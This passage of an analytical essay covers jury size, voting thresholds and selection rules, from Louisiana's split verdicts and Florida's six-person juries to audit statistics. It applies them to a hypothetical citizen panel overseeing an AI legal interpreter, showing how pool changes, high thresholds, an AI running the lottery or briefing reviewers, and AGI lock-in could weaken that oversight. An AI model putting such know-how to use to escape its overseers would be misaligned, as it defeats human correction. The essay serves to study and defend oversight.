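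In December 2017 and January 2018, Red C recruited 13 people to replace members who had left. One recruiter found seven of them by phone, through his or her own friends and family. The seven attended one weekend meeting, on 13 and 14 January, and voted on how Ireland should run referendums.

The Assembly's staff discovered the problem through a random check of the recruitment. Gleeson reports in *Seven Citizens' Assembly members not randomly recruited* that the recruiter was experienced and had passed regular quality assessments. Nothing in the official statements suggests that the recruiter wanted to influence the votes, and finding people through friends is much easier than knocking on strangers' doors. The quotas did not prevent this, because a recruiter's friends can include people of the right age, sex and class.

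RTÉ reported that Red C apologised and suspended the recruiter. The company also audited all its recruitment for the Assembly and concluded that this was an isolated incident. The Assembly removed the seven members and published the audit. Its chair, Mary Laffoy, then reviewed the results of the January meeting and announced that the majority view on four questions could no longer be determined. One was a 52% vote on how to count ballots with more than two options, and another was a 51% vote for holding referendums over several days. Removing seven votes can reverse results that close, since a motion that passed by 51 to 48 would lose by 44 to 48 if all seven had voted for it.

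The recruitment problem damaged the Assembly's reputation beyond those four votes. The Assembly's earlier recommendations had led the government to plan a referendum on abortion, and opponents now argued that the problem cast doubt on whether it should go ahead, according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens’ Assembly chair rejects criticism of 8th report*. Laffoy rejected this, and the seven had not been members when the Assembly discussed abortion. The Assembly had chosen to finish that topic with 95 members instead of bringing in new people for the last two weekends, because newcomers would have missed too much of the evidence. This also meant there were no late replacements whose recruitment anyone could question.

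## Choosing the panel's size and the votes it needs

A group can hold its fair share of seats on average and still have little influence if the panel is small or can decide without the group's votes. A rule-setter who cannot keep a group off a panel can therefore get much the same result by changing the panel's size or its voting threshold (the number of members who must agree).

### Calculating a group's influence

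Suppose a court draws n members at random from a large pool, and a share p of the pool belongs to some group. The binomial formula gives the chance that exactly k members of the panel come from that group:

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If n panel members are drawn at random from a large pool, and a group makes up a share p of that pool, the chance that the panel includes nobody from the group is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group that is 10% of the pool, that chance is 28% with twelve members (0.9¹²) and 53% with six (0.9⁶). The group's average share of seats is 10% at either size, so an inspector who checked only averages would miss the difference.

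The formula also shows the effect of the voting threshold. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the pool and its members all vote the same way, against everyone else.

| Votes needed, out of twelve | Seats the group needs to block a decision | Chance that it has them |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 93% |
| 11 | 2 | 73% |
| 10 | 3 | 44% |
| 9 | 4 | 21% |
| 7 | 6 | 2% |

The group averages 2.4 seats under all of these rules. But requiring nine votes instead of unanimity reduces its power to block as much as cutting its share of the pool from 20% to 2% would.

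The formula assumes that each seat is drawn independently, which isn't true if there are quotas, if lawyers can strike candidates, or if the pool is very small. The table also assumes that members vote the way they first lean, but real members persuade one another. In Maricopa County, only about 7% of criminal juries deadlocked, although nearly all of them probably started with some disagreement. The table's percentages are therefore the chance that a group has enough seats to block a decision, which is much higher than the chance that it will block one.

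### Louisiana's nine-vote verdicts

Louisiana's constitution of 1898 let nine of twelve jurors convict in serious cases that did not carry the death penalty. According to the Associated Press's *An Odd Louisiana Law Discriminates And Drives Incarceration*, the drafters said they aimed to "perpetuate the supremacy of the Anglo-Saxon race in Louisiana". They pursued this aim mainly by removing Black voters from the rolls.

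They were more careful about juries, because the U.S. Senate had just called for an investigation into the exclusion of Black jurors in the state. The chairman of the convention's judiciary committee presented the nine-vote rule as a cure for the delays that led mobs to lynch suspects. A New Orleans newspaper had made a similar argument in 1893, after a mob lynched three Black men.

The evidence of a racial purpose is still strong. Frampton (2018) found in *The Jim Crow Jury* that white Southerners promoted such rules to cancel the veto of an occasional Black juror. One North Carolina newspaper complained in 1899 that a single Black juror would "tie the jury every time", and asked why nine votes should not be enough. In *State v. Maxie* (2018, reprinted in the *Joint Appendix* to a later Supreme Court case), the Louisiana judge Stephen Beasley heard testimony from historians and concluded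 that racial discrimination had motivated the state's rule.

About 16% of the people eligible for jury service in New Orleans were Black, according to the Louisiana magazine 64 Parishes. By the binomial formula, a fair draw would have put at least one Black juror on 88% of juries, but only 11% of juries would have had the four Black jurors needed to block a nine-vote verdict. Officials could avoid openly breaking federal law by letting some Black people serve, without giving them much power over verdicts.

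Louisiana's new constitution, drafted in 1973, raised the threshold to ten votes. Defenders of split verdicts said that allowing them saved the cost of retrials and stopped one or two unreasonable jurors from preventing a conviction. These are real advantages. A racist juror, for example, can use a veto to protect a white defendant. But the overruled jurors in Louisiana were disproportionately Black.

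The Advocate, a Louisiana newspaper, collected the jury votes behind 993 convictions by twelve-person juries, mostly from 2011 to 2016. One or two jurors had disagreed with the verdict in 40% of the convictions. The share was 43% for Black defendants and 33% for white defendants.

Frampton used the newspaper's records to examine 190 split verdicts by racially mixed juries, and testified about them in *Maxie*:

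| | Share of all votes | Share of dissenting votes |
|---|---|---|
| Black jurors | 31% | 51% |
| White jurors | 64% | 43% |

A Black juror on these juries was about 2.4 times as likely to dissent as a white juror. His published article covers 199 verdicts and reports the same pattern.

The comparison is convincing because Black and white jurors heard the same evidence in the same trials. But it leaves out unanimous verdicts, so it exaggerates how often jurors of different races disagree overall. It also cannot show how many convictions would have failed under a unanimity rule. One dissenter told The Advocate that she might have voted guilty after a longer discussion, while another said he would have held out.

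Frampton testified that deliberations tend to be shorter when juries don't need unanimity, because they can stop once they have enough votes. In The Advocate's data, though, the median split verdict took 121 minutes and the median unanimous one took 77, probably because the split juries had harder cases. Those juries might have talked even longer if they had needed all twelve votes.

### Combining the threshold with other rules

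The ten-vote rule made strikes more powerful because a prosecutor who wanted to overrule Black jurors only had to keep their number below three. Calvin Collier's first trial for armed robbery in Baton Rouge ended in deadlock, with three Black jurors on the panel. At his second trial, the prosecution made eight strikes, all against Black candidates. Two Black jurors remained, and the jury convicted him by ten votes to two. In 1989 the state's supreme court ordered a new trial, saying the record strongly suggested a strategy of limiting the jury to two Black members. Collier then accepted a plea deal.

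Even a modest loss of seats could have this effect. In Terrebonne Parish, Louisiana, the average jury in The Advocate's data had 1.3 Black members, but would have had 2.1 if it had matched the population. About a third of randomly drawn juries there would have had at least three Black members, but only one in 16 actual juries did.

Prosecutors could also choose the voting rule by choosing the charge. Louisiana tried less serious felonies before six jurors, who had to be unanimous. *Brief of Amicus Curiae JonRe Taylor in Support of Petitioner* (Frampton, 2020) quotes a state senator and former prosecutor who admitted that he and his colleagues sometimes brought a more serious charge in a hard case, because it was easier to get ten votes out of twelve than six out of six. The formula supports his claim, because if 80% of the pool leans towards conviction and nobody changes their mind, at least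 ten of twelve jurors will vote to convict 56% of the time, but all six of six will do so only 26% of the time.

Louisiana voters ended split jury verdicts in November 2018 for crimes committed from 2019 onwards, with 64% in favour according to The Nation. That left Oregon as the only state that allowed them. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Supreme Court reversed a murder conviction that had rested on a 10–2 vote and held that the Sixth Amendment requires unanimity for serious crimes in every state. In 2021 it refused to extend that ruling to prisoners whose ordinary appeals were over.

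One of them was Thedrick Edwards. In 2007, a Baton Rouge jury of eleven white people and one Black person convicted him of eight crimes. The Black juror, JonRe Taylor, voted to acquit him of all eight. Frampton's 2020 brief on her behalf shows how the threshold worked alongside earlier stages of selection. Black people were about 45% of the local population but only 11 of the 40 candidates. The prosecution had five of them removed for cause and struck five more, which left only Taylor, and the ten-vote rule allowed the jury to convict without her vote.

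### Florida's juries of six

Florida has used six-person juries in all but capital cases since 1877. Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when the federal government protected Black citizens' rights in the South, ended that year. Nelson, Harawa and Kemmitt (2026), writing for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, argue that the state designed its law to prevent Black citizens from serving on juries.

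Cutting the jury from twelve to six would mainly have strengthened the effect of excluding Black people from the jury lists. Nearly half of Florida's population was Black, so a fair draw of six would have produced a jury with no Black members only about 2% of the time. But if officials had already reduced the Black share of the jury list to 10%, the smaller jury would have raised that chance from 28% to 53%.

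The Supreme Court upheld Florida's six-person juries in *Williams v. Florida* (1970) by seven votes to one. The majority considered the number twelve a historical accident and thought a jury of six would represent the community almost as well. Their view of representation is roughly right for a group that makes up half of the pool, but badly wrong for a group that makes up a tenth.

A six-person jury convicted Hamed Kian, a Florida chiropractor, of practising with a suspended licence, and he is now asking the Court to overrule *Williams*. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors*, reports that the justices agreed on 15 June 2026 to hear his case, *Kian v. Florida*. His lawyers rely mainly on history. They argue that "jury" could only have meant twelve people when the states ratified the Sixth Amendment in 1791, and that later judges had no authority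 to change the number based on social science. Florida replies that overruling *Williams* would endanger thousands of convictions there and in the five other states that use six jurors in some criminal trials.

By November the Court had also agreed to let the federal government join the oral argument, according to Law360's *Justices Let DOJ Argue In Case Over Criminal Jury Size*. The case still appeared undecided in early December 2026. If Kian wins, a group that makes up 20% of the pool would have at least one member on 93% of Florida's randomly drawn juries instead of 74%, before any strikes.

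### What research has found about size

Cato Institute's *Kian v. Florida*, a summary by a libertarian research group that supports Kian, states that larger juries deliberate more thoroughly, remember evidence more accurately and represent the community better. The claim about representation follows from arithmetic. In a 1997 meta-analysis of 17 studies, Michael Saks and Mollie Marti found that larger juries deliberate longer and deadlock more often, but they described better recall of testimony only as a possibility.

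It is less clear whether smaller juries convict more often. If each juror independently had a 95% chance of voting guilty, a six-person jury would vote unanimously to convict 74% of the time and a twelve-person jury 54%. But most juries that start out divided still reach a verdict, so the real difference is probably much smaller.

A panel of 100, the size of many citizens' assemblies, would almost always include someone from a group that makes up 10% of the pool. But each member would have less time to speak, and organisers would have to recruit and pay many more people.

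### Votes to overturn an AI interpreter's ruling

A citizen panel reviewing an AI legal interpreter would need a rule for what happens if it falls short of the required votes. Suppose the AI's ruling stands unless enough members vote to overturn it. The table shows how often a randomly drawn panel would overturn a doubtful ruling, assuming members vote according to their initial leaning.

| Share of the pool that would overturn the ruling | 7 votes of 12 | 8 votes of 12 | 51 votes of 100 | 67 votes of 100 |
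|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 44% | 97% | 9% |
| 50% | 39% | 19% | 46% | Under 0.1% |
| 40% | 16% | 6% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

A rule-setter could make the AI's rulings much harder to overturn with two modest changes. Reducing the share of critics in the pool from 50% to 40% lowers the chance that a twelve-member panel overturns a ruling from 39% to 16%. Also requiring one more vote lowers it to 6%. Each change would be easy to defend in public, the first as a stricter test of competence and the second as a safeguard against hasty decisions.

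One reason for the higher threshold is that a small panel may not represent the pool. When only 40% of the pool would overturn a ruling, a panel of twelve that needs seven votes will still overturn it 16% of the time. Requiring eight votes makes this rarer, but it also means that a ruling 60% of the pool rejects will usually stand. A panel of 100 with a simple majority makes both errors less often, so a designer worried about unrepresentative panels should enlarge the panel before raising the threshold.

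A larger panel also reproduces any skew in its pool more reliably. With 100 members, the same drop in critics, from 50% to 40% of the pool, cuts the chance of overturning the ruling from 46% to 2%. A designer who chooses a large panel has even more reason to get the earlier stages of selection right.

Whether a ruling stands by default when neither side gets seven votes matters as much as the threshold itself. A demanding threshold for overturning rulings would protect the AI and whoever configured it, just as a demanding threshold for conviction protects a criminal defendant from the state. A charter could reverse this by cancelling any disputed ruling that gets fewer than seven of the twelve votes in its favour. A ruling that 40% of the pool opposed would then be cancelled 33% of the time instead of 16%, even though the panelists voted the same way.

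## How selection rules could steer a citizen panel over an AI interpreter for decades

No citizen panel oversees an AI legal interpreter, so any account of how selection rules could steer such a panel is an inference from juries, lay courts and citizens' assemblies, supplemented by arithmetic and economic theory. But existing proposals for citizen oversight of AI show where a rule-setter would have discretion.

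### A council with most of its rules unwritten

In June 2026 the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas, published a detailed proposal in Tech Policy Press for a People's AI Constitution Council. Its members would choose three constitutions for AI models, and a developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three.

| Clause | What it leaves open |
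|---|---|
| 100 randomly selected people form a representative group | Which traits must match the country, which source list to use, who runs the draw |
| Members serve two-year terms | Pay, removal, replacement, reappointment |
| Members first receive a three-month briefing | Who picks the experts, whether critics of AI contribute |
| A government centre analyses the submitted constitutions | What counts as an undue risk, whether a submission that fails drops out |
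| The centre can reconvene the Council | Whether anyone else can |

The most important gap is the meaning of "representative". A hundred people can match the country's population by age, sex and region and still trust AI much more than the population as a whole. Few people accept an invitation even to an ordinary assembly, and the Council would ask for two years of service plus three months of training. People who find AI exciting or already work with it would probably accept more often than others. Whoever chooses the quota categories would decide whether to correct for that difference.

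Frazier does not say who would run the draw. The only agency in the proposal is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, so the job could fall to it by default. CAISI would already play a central part in compiling and vetting the voters' training material. It would also analyse the submissions, test the models trained on the chosen constitutions, and suggest amendments if AI advanced quickly. Frazier stresses that CAISI would not select constitutions, but these roles would still give it a good deal of influence.

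AI companies could also influence the panel. Experts from government and industry would write the training material, and the leading AI developers would submit constitutions, so a developer could help train the people who judge its entry. Members of the public would need 100,000 signatures to submit a constitution, which the developers would not need.

Some features limit the possible damage. Developers willing to give up federal contracts could ignore all three constitutions, and each new Council could replace the previous one's choices. Frazier calls the proposal a brief sketch and expects problems in the details, so the gaps are no sign of bad intent.

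A government would still have reasons to fill the panels in its own favour. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier and Nicolas McMullan argue that politicians will want to regulate AI constitutions because a small edit affects everything a future model learns, the text is in plain English, and an amendment about patriotism or child safety is easy to advertise to voters. They think the First Amendment would block many direct edits, but that the government has more freedom in choosing which models to buy.

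If they are right, some of the pressure could shift to the Council. A government that cannot change a company's constitution could still set the quotas for the people who choose among constitutions. This is an inference, but Frazier (2026) warns in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* that biased actors could capture AI constitutions or bend them towards political interests.

### Four changes that sound reasonable

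Suppose a citizen panel has more power than Frazier's Council. A country has an AI legal interpreter that applies its charter. Whenever someone disputes a ruling, a lottery picks twelve citizens from a pool, and seven votes overturn the ruling. At the start, half the people in the pool are critics, meaning they would vote to overturn a typical disputed ruling.

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a blog essay that supports using randomly chosen juries to oversee advanced AI, argues that random selection protects these juries from capture. A lottery stops officials from picking friendly members by name, but it doesn't protect against changes to the pool. Each of the following changes could reduce the critics' share of the pool.

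Officials might introduce a technical-competence test after a panel visibly misunderstands a ruling. If the test covers how the interpreter works, people who use it every day will do better than people who avoid it, some of whom avoid it because they distrust it. The test could therefore exclude a larger share of critics than of other candidates, even without any questions about opinions. If 72% of critics and 80% of everyone else pass, critics fall from 50% of the pool to about 47%.

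Screening out people who are hostile to AI also has a legitimate purpose, because someone who would overturn any ruling just because a machine made it cannot judge a case fairly. But a question such as "Should an AI interpret our charter?" would also remove people who dislike the arrangement but could still judge a ruling on its merits, much as death qualification removes people who could judge guilt fairly. It would not remove people who would uphold every ruling because they assume the AI is right.

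The government could change the source list to save money. It might draw names from accounts on the website where people pay their taxes and consult the interpreter, since those addresses are current. This would exclude people who prefer to deal with officials on paper. England changed its jury lists in a similar way in the 1920s, when a measure to save on printing disqualified some women who owned property.

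Longer terms would spare the country the expense of constantly training new members. But if members can serve again, whoever reappoints them can drop the ones who cause trouble, the danger Bentham saw in regular paid jurors. Even without reappointment, a long term makes the result of a single draw last for years. At the start, 39% of randomly drawn panels have the seven critics needed to overturn a typical ruling. If a new panel hears each case, the interpreter wins some disputes and loses others, but a panel that sits for six years either has seven critics for its whole term or never does. An official who could choose the date of the draw, or find a fault in the first draw and order another, would have a lot to gain. The assemblies that Lempert proposes largely avoid this problem, because each would consider only one ruling.

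If critics passed each of these four filters at 90% of the rate for everyone else, their share of the pool would fall from 50% to just under 40%. The 90% is hypothetical, but death qualification in Wake County, North Carolina, had a larger effect on Black candidates, who passed at a relative rate of about 83%.

### Ten years at one point a year

The changes could be gradual. Suppose they lower the critics' share of the pool by one percentage point a year, and a new panel hears each of the country's 20 disputed rulings a year. The figures in the table come from the binomial formula, on the assumption that members vote the way they first lean.

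| Year | Critics in the pool | Chance that a panel overturns a ruling | Expected reversals out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 39% | 7.7 |
| 2 | 48% | 33% | 6.7 |
| 4 | 46% | 28% | 5.7 |
| 6 | 44% | 24% | 4.8 |
| 8 | 42% | 20% | 3.9 |
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 3.2 |

The critics' share of the pool falls by a fifth, and the chance of a reversal falls by more than half. Over the ten years, panels overturn about 51 of the 200 disputed rulings, compared with about 77 if the pool had stayed the same.

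This would be hard to notice as it happened. The expected number of reversals never drops by much more than half a case a year, while chance typically moves the actual count about two cases above or below its average. A reporter who compared this year with last year would learn almost nothing, and the count would sometimes rise. Each rule change would also have its own explanation, and the officials who made the first change might have left before the fourth.

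### Why the effect might be smaller

Demographic traits are often poor guides to what people think, which limits how much a rule-setter can steer a panel by changing the pool's demographic mix. Suppose that 55% of people under 45 are critics, compared with 45% of older people. Cutting the younger group from 50% of the pool to 25% would be a drastic and obvious change, but it would lower the critics' share only from 50% to 47.5%, and the chance of a reversal from 39% to 32%. A rule-setter would do better with a rule that tracks attitudes directly, such as the hostility screen, or one that lets people select themselves, such as a long and badly paid term.

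Coalitions also change over the years. People who want to overturn the interpreter when it allows a police search may defend it when it protects a religious school. The party effects in Gothenburg suggest that a pool favouring the interpreter in this year's disputes might go against it in the next decade's, so a rule-setter who wanted a particular reading of the charter would have to keep adjusting the rules.

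It would be easier to select panels that uphold the interpreter whatever it decides than panels that favor one political side. General trust in the system probably varies less from case to case than people's views on policing or religion do. That is a guess, since nobody has been able to measure it, but a designer should probably worry more about a pool that trusts the interpreter too much than about one that leans left or right.

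Deliberation might also change members' minds, which would make their initial leanings matter less than the table assumes. But in the experiment with a videotaped murder trial, an hour's discussion closed only a small part of the gap between people who would and would not consider a death sentence. A citizen panel that met for weeks might close more of such a gap, but it might also come to depend heavily on its briefings and on whoever writes them.

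### When the interpreter influences its own reviewers

A panel's decisions can affect which cases later panels see. In the court that Darmon and Reed propose for AI constitutions, an AI would sort users' complaints partly by whether they raise an ambiguity that precedent has not settled. A specialised version of the model would then pick out the most promising cases for the human members to choose from. The model would learn from the court's opinions in training and might also consult them while it worked.

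If the imagined citizen panel operated in the same way, its record after ten years of drift would contain about 149 decisions for the interpreter and 51 against, instead of 123 and 77. An AI that sorts complaints by precedent would therefore treat more questions as settled in the interpreter's favour, and fewer would reach a panel. The members would have the final say over which cases to accept, but only among the cases that reached them.

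The next version of the interpreter would also learn from the lopsided record. Darmon and Reed see an advantage in a model's ability to apply the reasoning in a few good opinions to very different situations, but the reasoning in a few skewed opinions could spread just as widely. Restoring the pool to 50% critics would not undo this, because the old decisions would still be in the training data.

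The same loop can work well if the panels are fair, because an interpreter trained on its overturned rulings should make fewer that citizens want to overturn. A falling reversal rate could therefore mean that the interpreter is improving or that its reviewers have become too friendly, and an auditor cannot tell which from the rate alone.

Officials might also give the interpreter administrative jobs, starting with the lottery, because it does them cheaply. The software faults in Hartford and Allen County went unnoticed for years even though the programs had no connection to the cases. If the interpreter ran the draw for its own reviewers, an ordinary fault could skew the panel without any hidden motive, and the officials best placed to find the fault might be relying on the same system to check their records.

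Whether AI should help brief the panel is a harder question, because that help could be valuable. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* suggests that jurors use open-source AI assistants to explain expert evidence and find counterarguments that the experts left out. Good assistants might make a competence test unnecessary.

AI assistants have leanings too. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore cites The Economist's comparison of 25 leading AI models with the World Values Survey, which covered people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person surveyed, and some models' answers were more secular or individualist than those of any society on Earth. The models also tended to compress the range of moral views. If a panel's assistant were the same model as the interpreter, the members would be checking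 a ruling with help from the system that made it. Different instructions might not solve this, since someone has to write them, and Coan and Surden found that rewording instructions could change a model's answer to a constitutional question. Landemore thinks several models in dialogue would do somewhat better, because their disagreements might leave a record people could examine, but a few companies would still control them.

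The most dangerous arrangement would let the interpreter rule on challenges to the panel's selection rules. Suppose the charter requires a "representative" panel and a citizen objects to the competence test. The meaning of "representative" is a question about the founding text, so formally the interpreter would decide it. If the interpreter approves the test, the citizen can appeal only to a panel whose members have all passed it. English law had a better rule in 1682, when a sheriff with a stake in a case could not choose its jury. According to *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (2024), shifting judgment around can also concentrate it. A country would concentrate nearly all of it in one system if that system issued the rulings, briefed the panel and decided challenges to the panel's selection rules.

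### Panels that choose their successors

Economists have studied bodies whose current members choose future voters. Their models apply to a citizen panel only if its members can influence the selection rules, for example by setting the pass mark for the competence test or ruling on challenges to it.

In *Voting for Voters* (1998), Barberà, Maschler and Shalev wanted to understand why some societies keep their defining features while others change beyond their founders' recognition. They modelled a society that admits new members over a fixed number of rounds. One vote is enough to admit someone, nobody leaves, and in the simplest version each member only wants to spend time with friends and avoid enemies.

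A member may do better by delaying a friend's admission, because a friend who joins can vote in the next round. Suppose there are two rounds, and a founder likes Ann, who would bring in two people he dislikes. If he admits her at once, he gets two rounds with Ann, worth 2, and one round with two enemies, worth about -2, for a total of about 0. If he waits until the last round, he gets one round with Ann and no enemies, worth 1. Barberà and colleagues also found cases in which a member benefits from admitting an enemy. A panel member who reasoned like this founder would judge a competence test by how the people who passed it were likely to vote.

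In *Dynamic voting in clubs*, Roberts (2015) studied clubs that change their size by majority vote and then vote again with their new membership. He assumed that people can be ranked by how large a club they prefer, and that those who prefer a smaller club join first. Under these assumptions, the club grows or shrinks in one direction until it stops.

A club can stop changing size because its median member, whose preference decides the vote, likes the present size. It can also stop because she wants a small change but fears the change that would follow. Suppose a club has 13 members and she would prefer 12, but a club of 12 would vote to shrink to 10. In Roberts's example, her yearly loss is the square of the distance between the club's size and her ideal. If the club stays at 13, she loses 1 a year. If it moves to 12, she loses nothing for one year and then 4 every year after. She will vote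 to stay at 13 as long as she gives each year at least a quarter of the weight she gives the year before.

Stability that depends on fear of the next step is fragile. If an unexpected shock dislodges the club, it will move in the direction its median member already wanted, whatever the shock was. The restraint also disappears if members care very little about the future. Short terms on a citizen panel may therefore have a drawback, because people who serve once may think less about later panels than people who expect to return. The drawback may be small, since they still have to live under the charter afterwards, and it has to be weighed against the dangers of repeat service.

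Drift reinforces itself when a change in membership produces a larger change in what the majority wants. Suppose a club takes in ten extra members. It will keep growing if the new median member's ideal size rises by more than ten, but will tend to shrink back or stay where it is if the ideal rises by less.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012) built on Roberts's results with a more general theory that also covers constitutions and coalitions. They found that an arrangement can last because the alternatives people would prefer are unstable. People may also resist a change that would benefit them, because of the further changes it would bring.

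Applied to the imagined panel, these models predict that the selection rules will stay the same if the median member is content with them, or expects one tightening to lead to another that goes too far. They predict that the rules will keep tightening if each change creates a majority that wants to tighten them further. For example, a panel that mostly trusts the interpreter might raise the pass mark slightly, and the next panel, which trusts the interpreter more, might raise the mark again.

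Roberts's theory of clubs is a rough guide here, because it assumes that people live forever and all want to belong, while most people ignore an invitation to an assembly. A designer can also give panel members no say over the selection rules. Whoever sets the rules then doesn't need to win a vote on the panel, so the theory gives no reason to expect the drift to stop.

### Why an AI-run institution could last longer

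People who try to make an institution permanent usually fail because its leaders die, its officials rebel or a foreign power intervenes. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, could remove most of these causes.

The argument starts with data storage. Computers can keep copies of the same information in several places and settle differences by majority. If each of three copies had an independent 1% chance of an error at the same point, a majority would be wrong there only about 0.03% of the time, and adding more copies would lower that further.

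Even a perfectly preserved text can be unclear when new disputes arise. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing an AI legal interpreter that understands the purpose of the rules and would never age or retire. The institution would ask a fresh copy, which has had no chance to pick up new values, to decide each hard case. In an important case, it could start many copies, give them the evidence and arguments in different orders, and treat disagreement among them as a warning.

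Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself. They call this feasible but do not claim it is likely. It depends on people learning how to give AI systems reliable goals, and they are more confident that computers could store a system's values than that a system which keeps learning would keep them. Death may also limit rulers' time in power less than one would think. They cite an analysis which found that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

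A selection rule can do a lot of harm over decades or centuries. England kept a property test for jurors for more than five centuries using only human officials. One ordinary way legal interpretations change is through the arrival of younger judges with different ideas, and an AI interpreter that never retires would remove it. Nobody would have to plan for permanence at the start, because an institution could first become stable enough to last a few decades and become more stable later.

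Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good to protect an institution against every kind of change except those that people endorse, such as democratic voting. A citizen panel could be one of these exceptions, since each generation would supply new members. But if the rest of the system were very stable, the panel's selection rules would be the obvious place to interfere. Whoever set the rules could preserve the interpreter's readings by limiting the pool to people who agreed with them, or change the readings by limiting the pool to people who disagreed and then letting the interpreter be retrained on the panel's decisions.

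### Would anyone object in time?

Published selection rules can be challenged in courts and elections, which should deter the crudest attempts to steer a panel, but many published rules have lasted a long time. Louisiana allowed split verdicts for 120 years, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld Florida's rule that women could be called for jury service only if they volunteered. Those rules had official justifications that judges were willing to accept, and each of the four changes to the imagined panel has a better justification than they did.

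Landemore gives a more hopeful precedent. Men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations kept the constitutions but corrected the exclusion. The correction was slow, however, and for juries it came from outside, through legislatures and courts. A country whose AI interpreter also decided what the charter required of its selection rules would have lost the route through the courts.

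Drift could also happen without anyone wanting it. The staff who run the competence test might add a question every year about the previous year's most embarrassing mistake, until the test was much harder than anyone had intended. Critics might get tired of losing and stop answering invitations. The panels would then be as skewed as if someone had planned it, but an auditor looking for a culprit would find none.

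Public opinion may change too. If the interpreter's rulings improve, fewer citizens will want to overturn them, and the critics' share of a fair pool should fall from 50% to 40%. The drift in the table is a problem only if critics become rarer in the pool than among citizens in general, so an auditor has to measure their share of both groups.

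## Testing for a skewed panel and protecting the rules

An auditor of a citizen panel can start with the methods American courts use to test jury pools. These work well for detecting a large gap in the representation of a group that officials count, such as women. They are much less effective at detecting slow changes in the panel's makeup and almost useless for detecting a change in its members' opinions, so a panel also needs safeguards that make its selection rules hard to abuse.

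### What a defendant has to prove

Missouri once let any woman avoid jury service by asking. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Duren v. Missouri* (1979) struck down this exemption and set out what a defendant must show to challenge a jury pool:

1. The missing group is a distinctive one in the community.
2. The group's share of jury pools is not fair and reasonable compared with its share of the community.
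3. The selection system itself causes the gap, which the Court called systematic exclusion.

A state can then justify the practice only by showing that it clearly serves a significant interest. The defendant doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to exclude the group.

Duren's lawyers, who included the future justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, followed women's share through Jackson County's selection process.

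| Stage | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Adult population | 54% |
| People summoned | 26.7% (2,992 of 11,197) |
| People who appeared | 14.5% (741 of 5,119) |

The county's first questionnaire carried a prominent notice telling women how to opt out, and the summons gave them a second chance. If a woman did not appear, the county assumed she had opted out. About 25% of the women it summoned came to court, compared with 53% of the men. These figures showed how large the gap was and where it arose. The gap also appeared in every weekly pool for almost a year, which ruled out chance.

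### Measuring the gap

If a group makes up 10% of a county's population but 7% of its jury pool, the absolute disparity is the difference between the two shares, or 3 percentage points. The comparative disparity is that difference divided by the group's share of the population, or 30%. This means the group has 30% fewer places in the pool than its share of the population would give it.

Neither number shows whether chance could explain the gap. Courts test this using the standard deviation, which measures how much the results of random draws typically differ from their average. If a court draws n people from a population in which the group's share is p, the standard deviation is √(n × p × (1 − p)).

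| People summoned | Expected from the group | Actual | Standard deviation | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 1 standard deviation |
| 1,000 | 100 | 70 | 9.5 | 3.2 standard deviations |

A fair draw of 100 people would include seven or fewer from the group about 21% of the time. A fair draw of 1,000 would include 70 or fewer less than 0.1% of the time. The disparity is the same in both cases, but it is good evidence of a problem only in the larger draw.

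The U.S. Supreme Court made this calculation in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about intentional discrimination, which has a separate legal test. In Hidalgo County, Texas, commissioners picked potential grand jurors by hand. Mexican Americans were 79.1% of the population, so a random draw of the 870 people summoned over 11 years would have included about 688 of them. The actual number was 339, a gap of about 29 standard deviations. The Court noted that social scientists doubt a draw was random once the gap exceeds two or three. Because the commissioners' method was also open to abuse, the state had to explain the gap, but it never called the commissioners to testify.

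Chief Justice Warren Burger objected that the majority had used the wrong population. Only 72% of the county's adults had Spanish surnames, and he estimated that about a fifth of them could not meet the literacy requirement. His criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain the county's disparity. If all other adults were eligible, Mexican Americans made up about 67% of eligible adults by Burger's figures, which still leaves a gap of nearly 18 standard deviations.

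The choice of population matters more when a rule-setter might be using eligibility to shape a panel. If an auditor compares the pool only with eligible people, the comparison leaves out everyone an unfair eligibility rule excludes. An auditor should therefore compare the pool with all adults to test the eligibility rules, and with eligible adults to test the later stages.

### Where each measure fails

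Many courts reject a claim if the absolute disparity is below ten percentage points. Under that rule, a group that makes up 8% of the population could be missing from the pool and a defendant would still have no claim. *Absolute Disparity at the Absolute Limit* (Nash, 2026) cites a calculation from a brief that the rule blocks most claims about Black underrepresentation in 75% of American counties, and most claims about Asian American and Latino underrepresentation in over 90%.

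Comparative disparity can exaggerate the gap for a small group. If a group is 3% of the population and two of its members appear in a pool of 100, the comparative disparity is 33%, but a fair draw would produce two or fewer about 42% of the time. For a large group, the measure can make an important gap look minor. If a group is 80% of the population but 70% of the pool, the comparative disparity is only 12.5%, yet the average number of seats held by everyone else on a jury of twelve rises from 2.4 to 3.6.

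With enough data, a standard deviation test flags gaps too small to matter, which is the opposite of a fixed threshold's weakness. If a court summoned 100,000 people and 9.8% came from a group that makes up 10% of the population, the gap would exceed two standard deviations, but the group would lose only about one-fortieth of a seat per jury.

The standard deviation calculation tests whether the result looks like one a random process would produce. Some judges also consider it illogical here, since courts excuse and disqualify people for reasons unrelated to chance, but the calculation doesn't assume that the process was random. If the gap is large, the auditor should find out which of those reasons caused it.

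Nash recommends using all three measures together, which is sensible because they serve different purposes. An auditor could use the standard deviation to decide whether a gap is real, then the disparities to judge whether it is large enough to matter.

### What *Berghuis* left open

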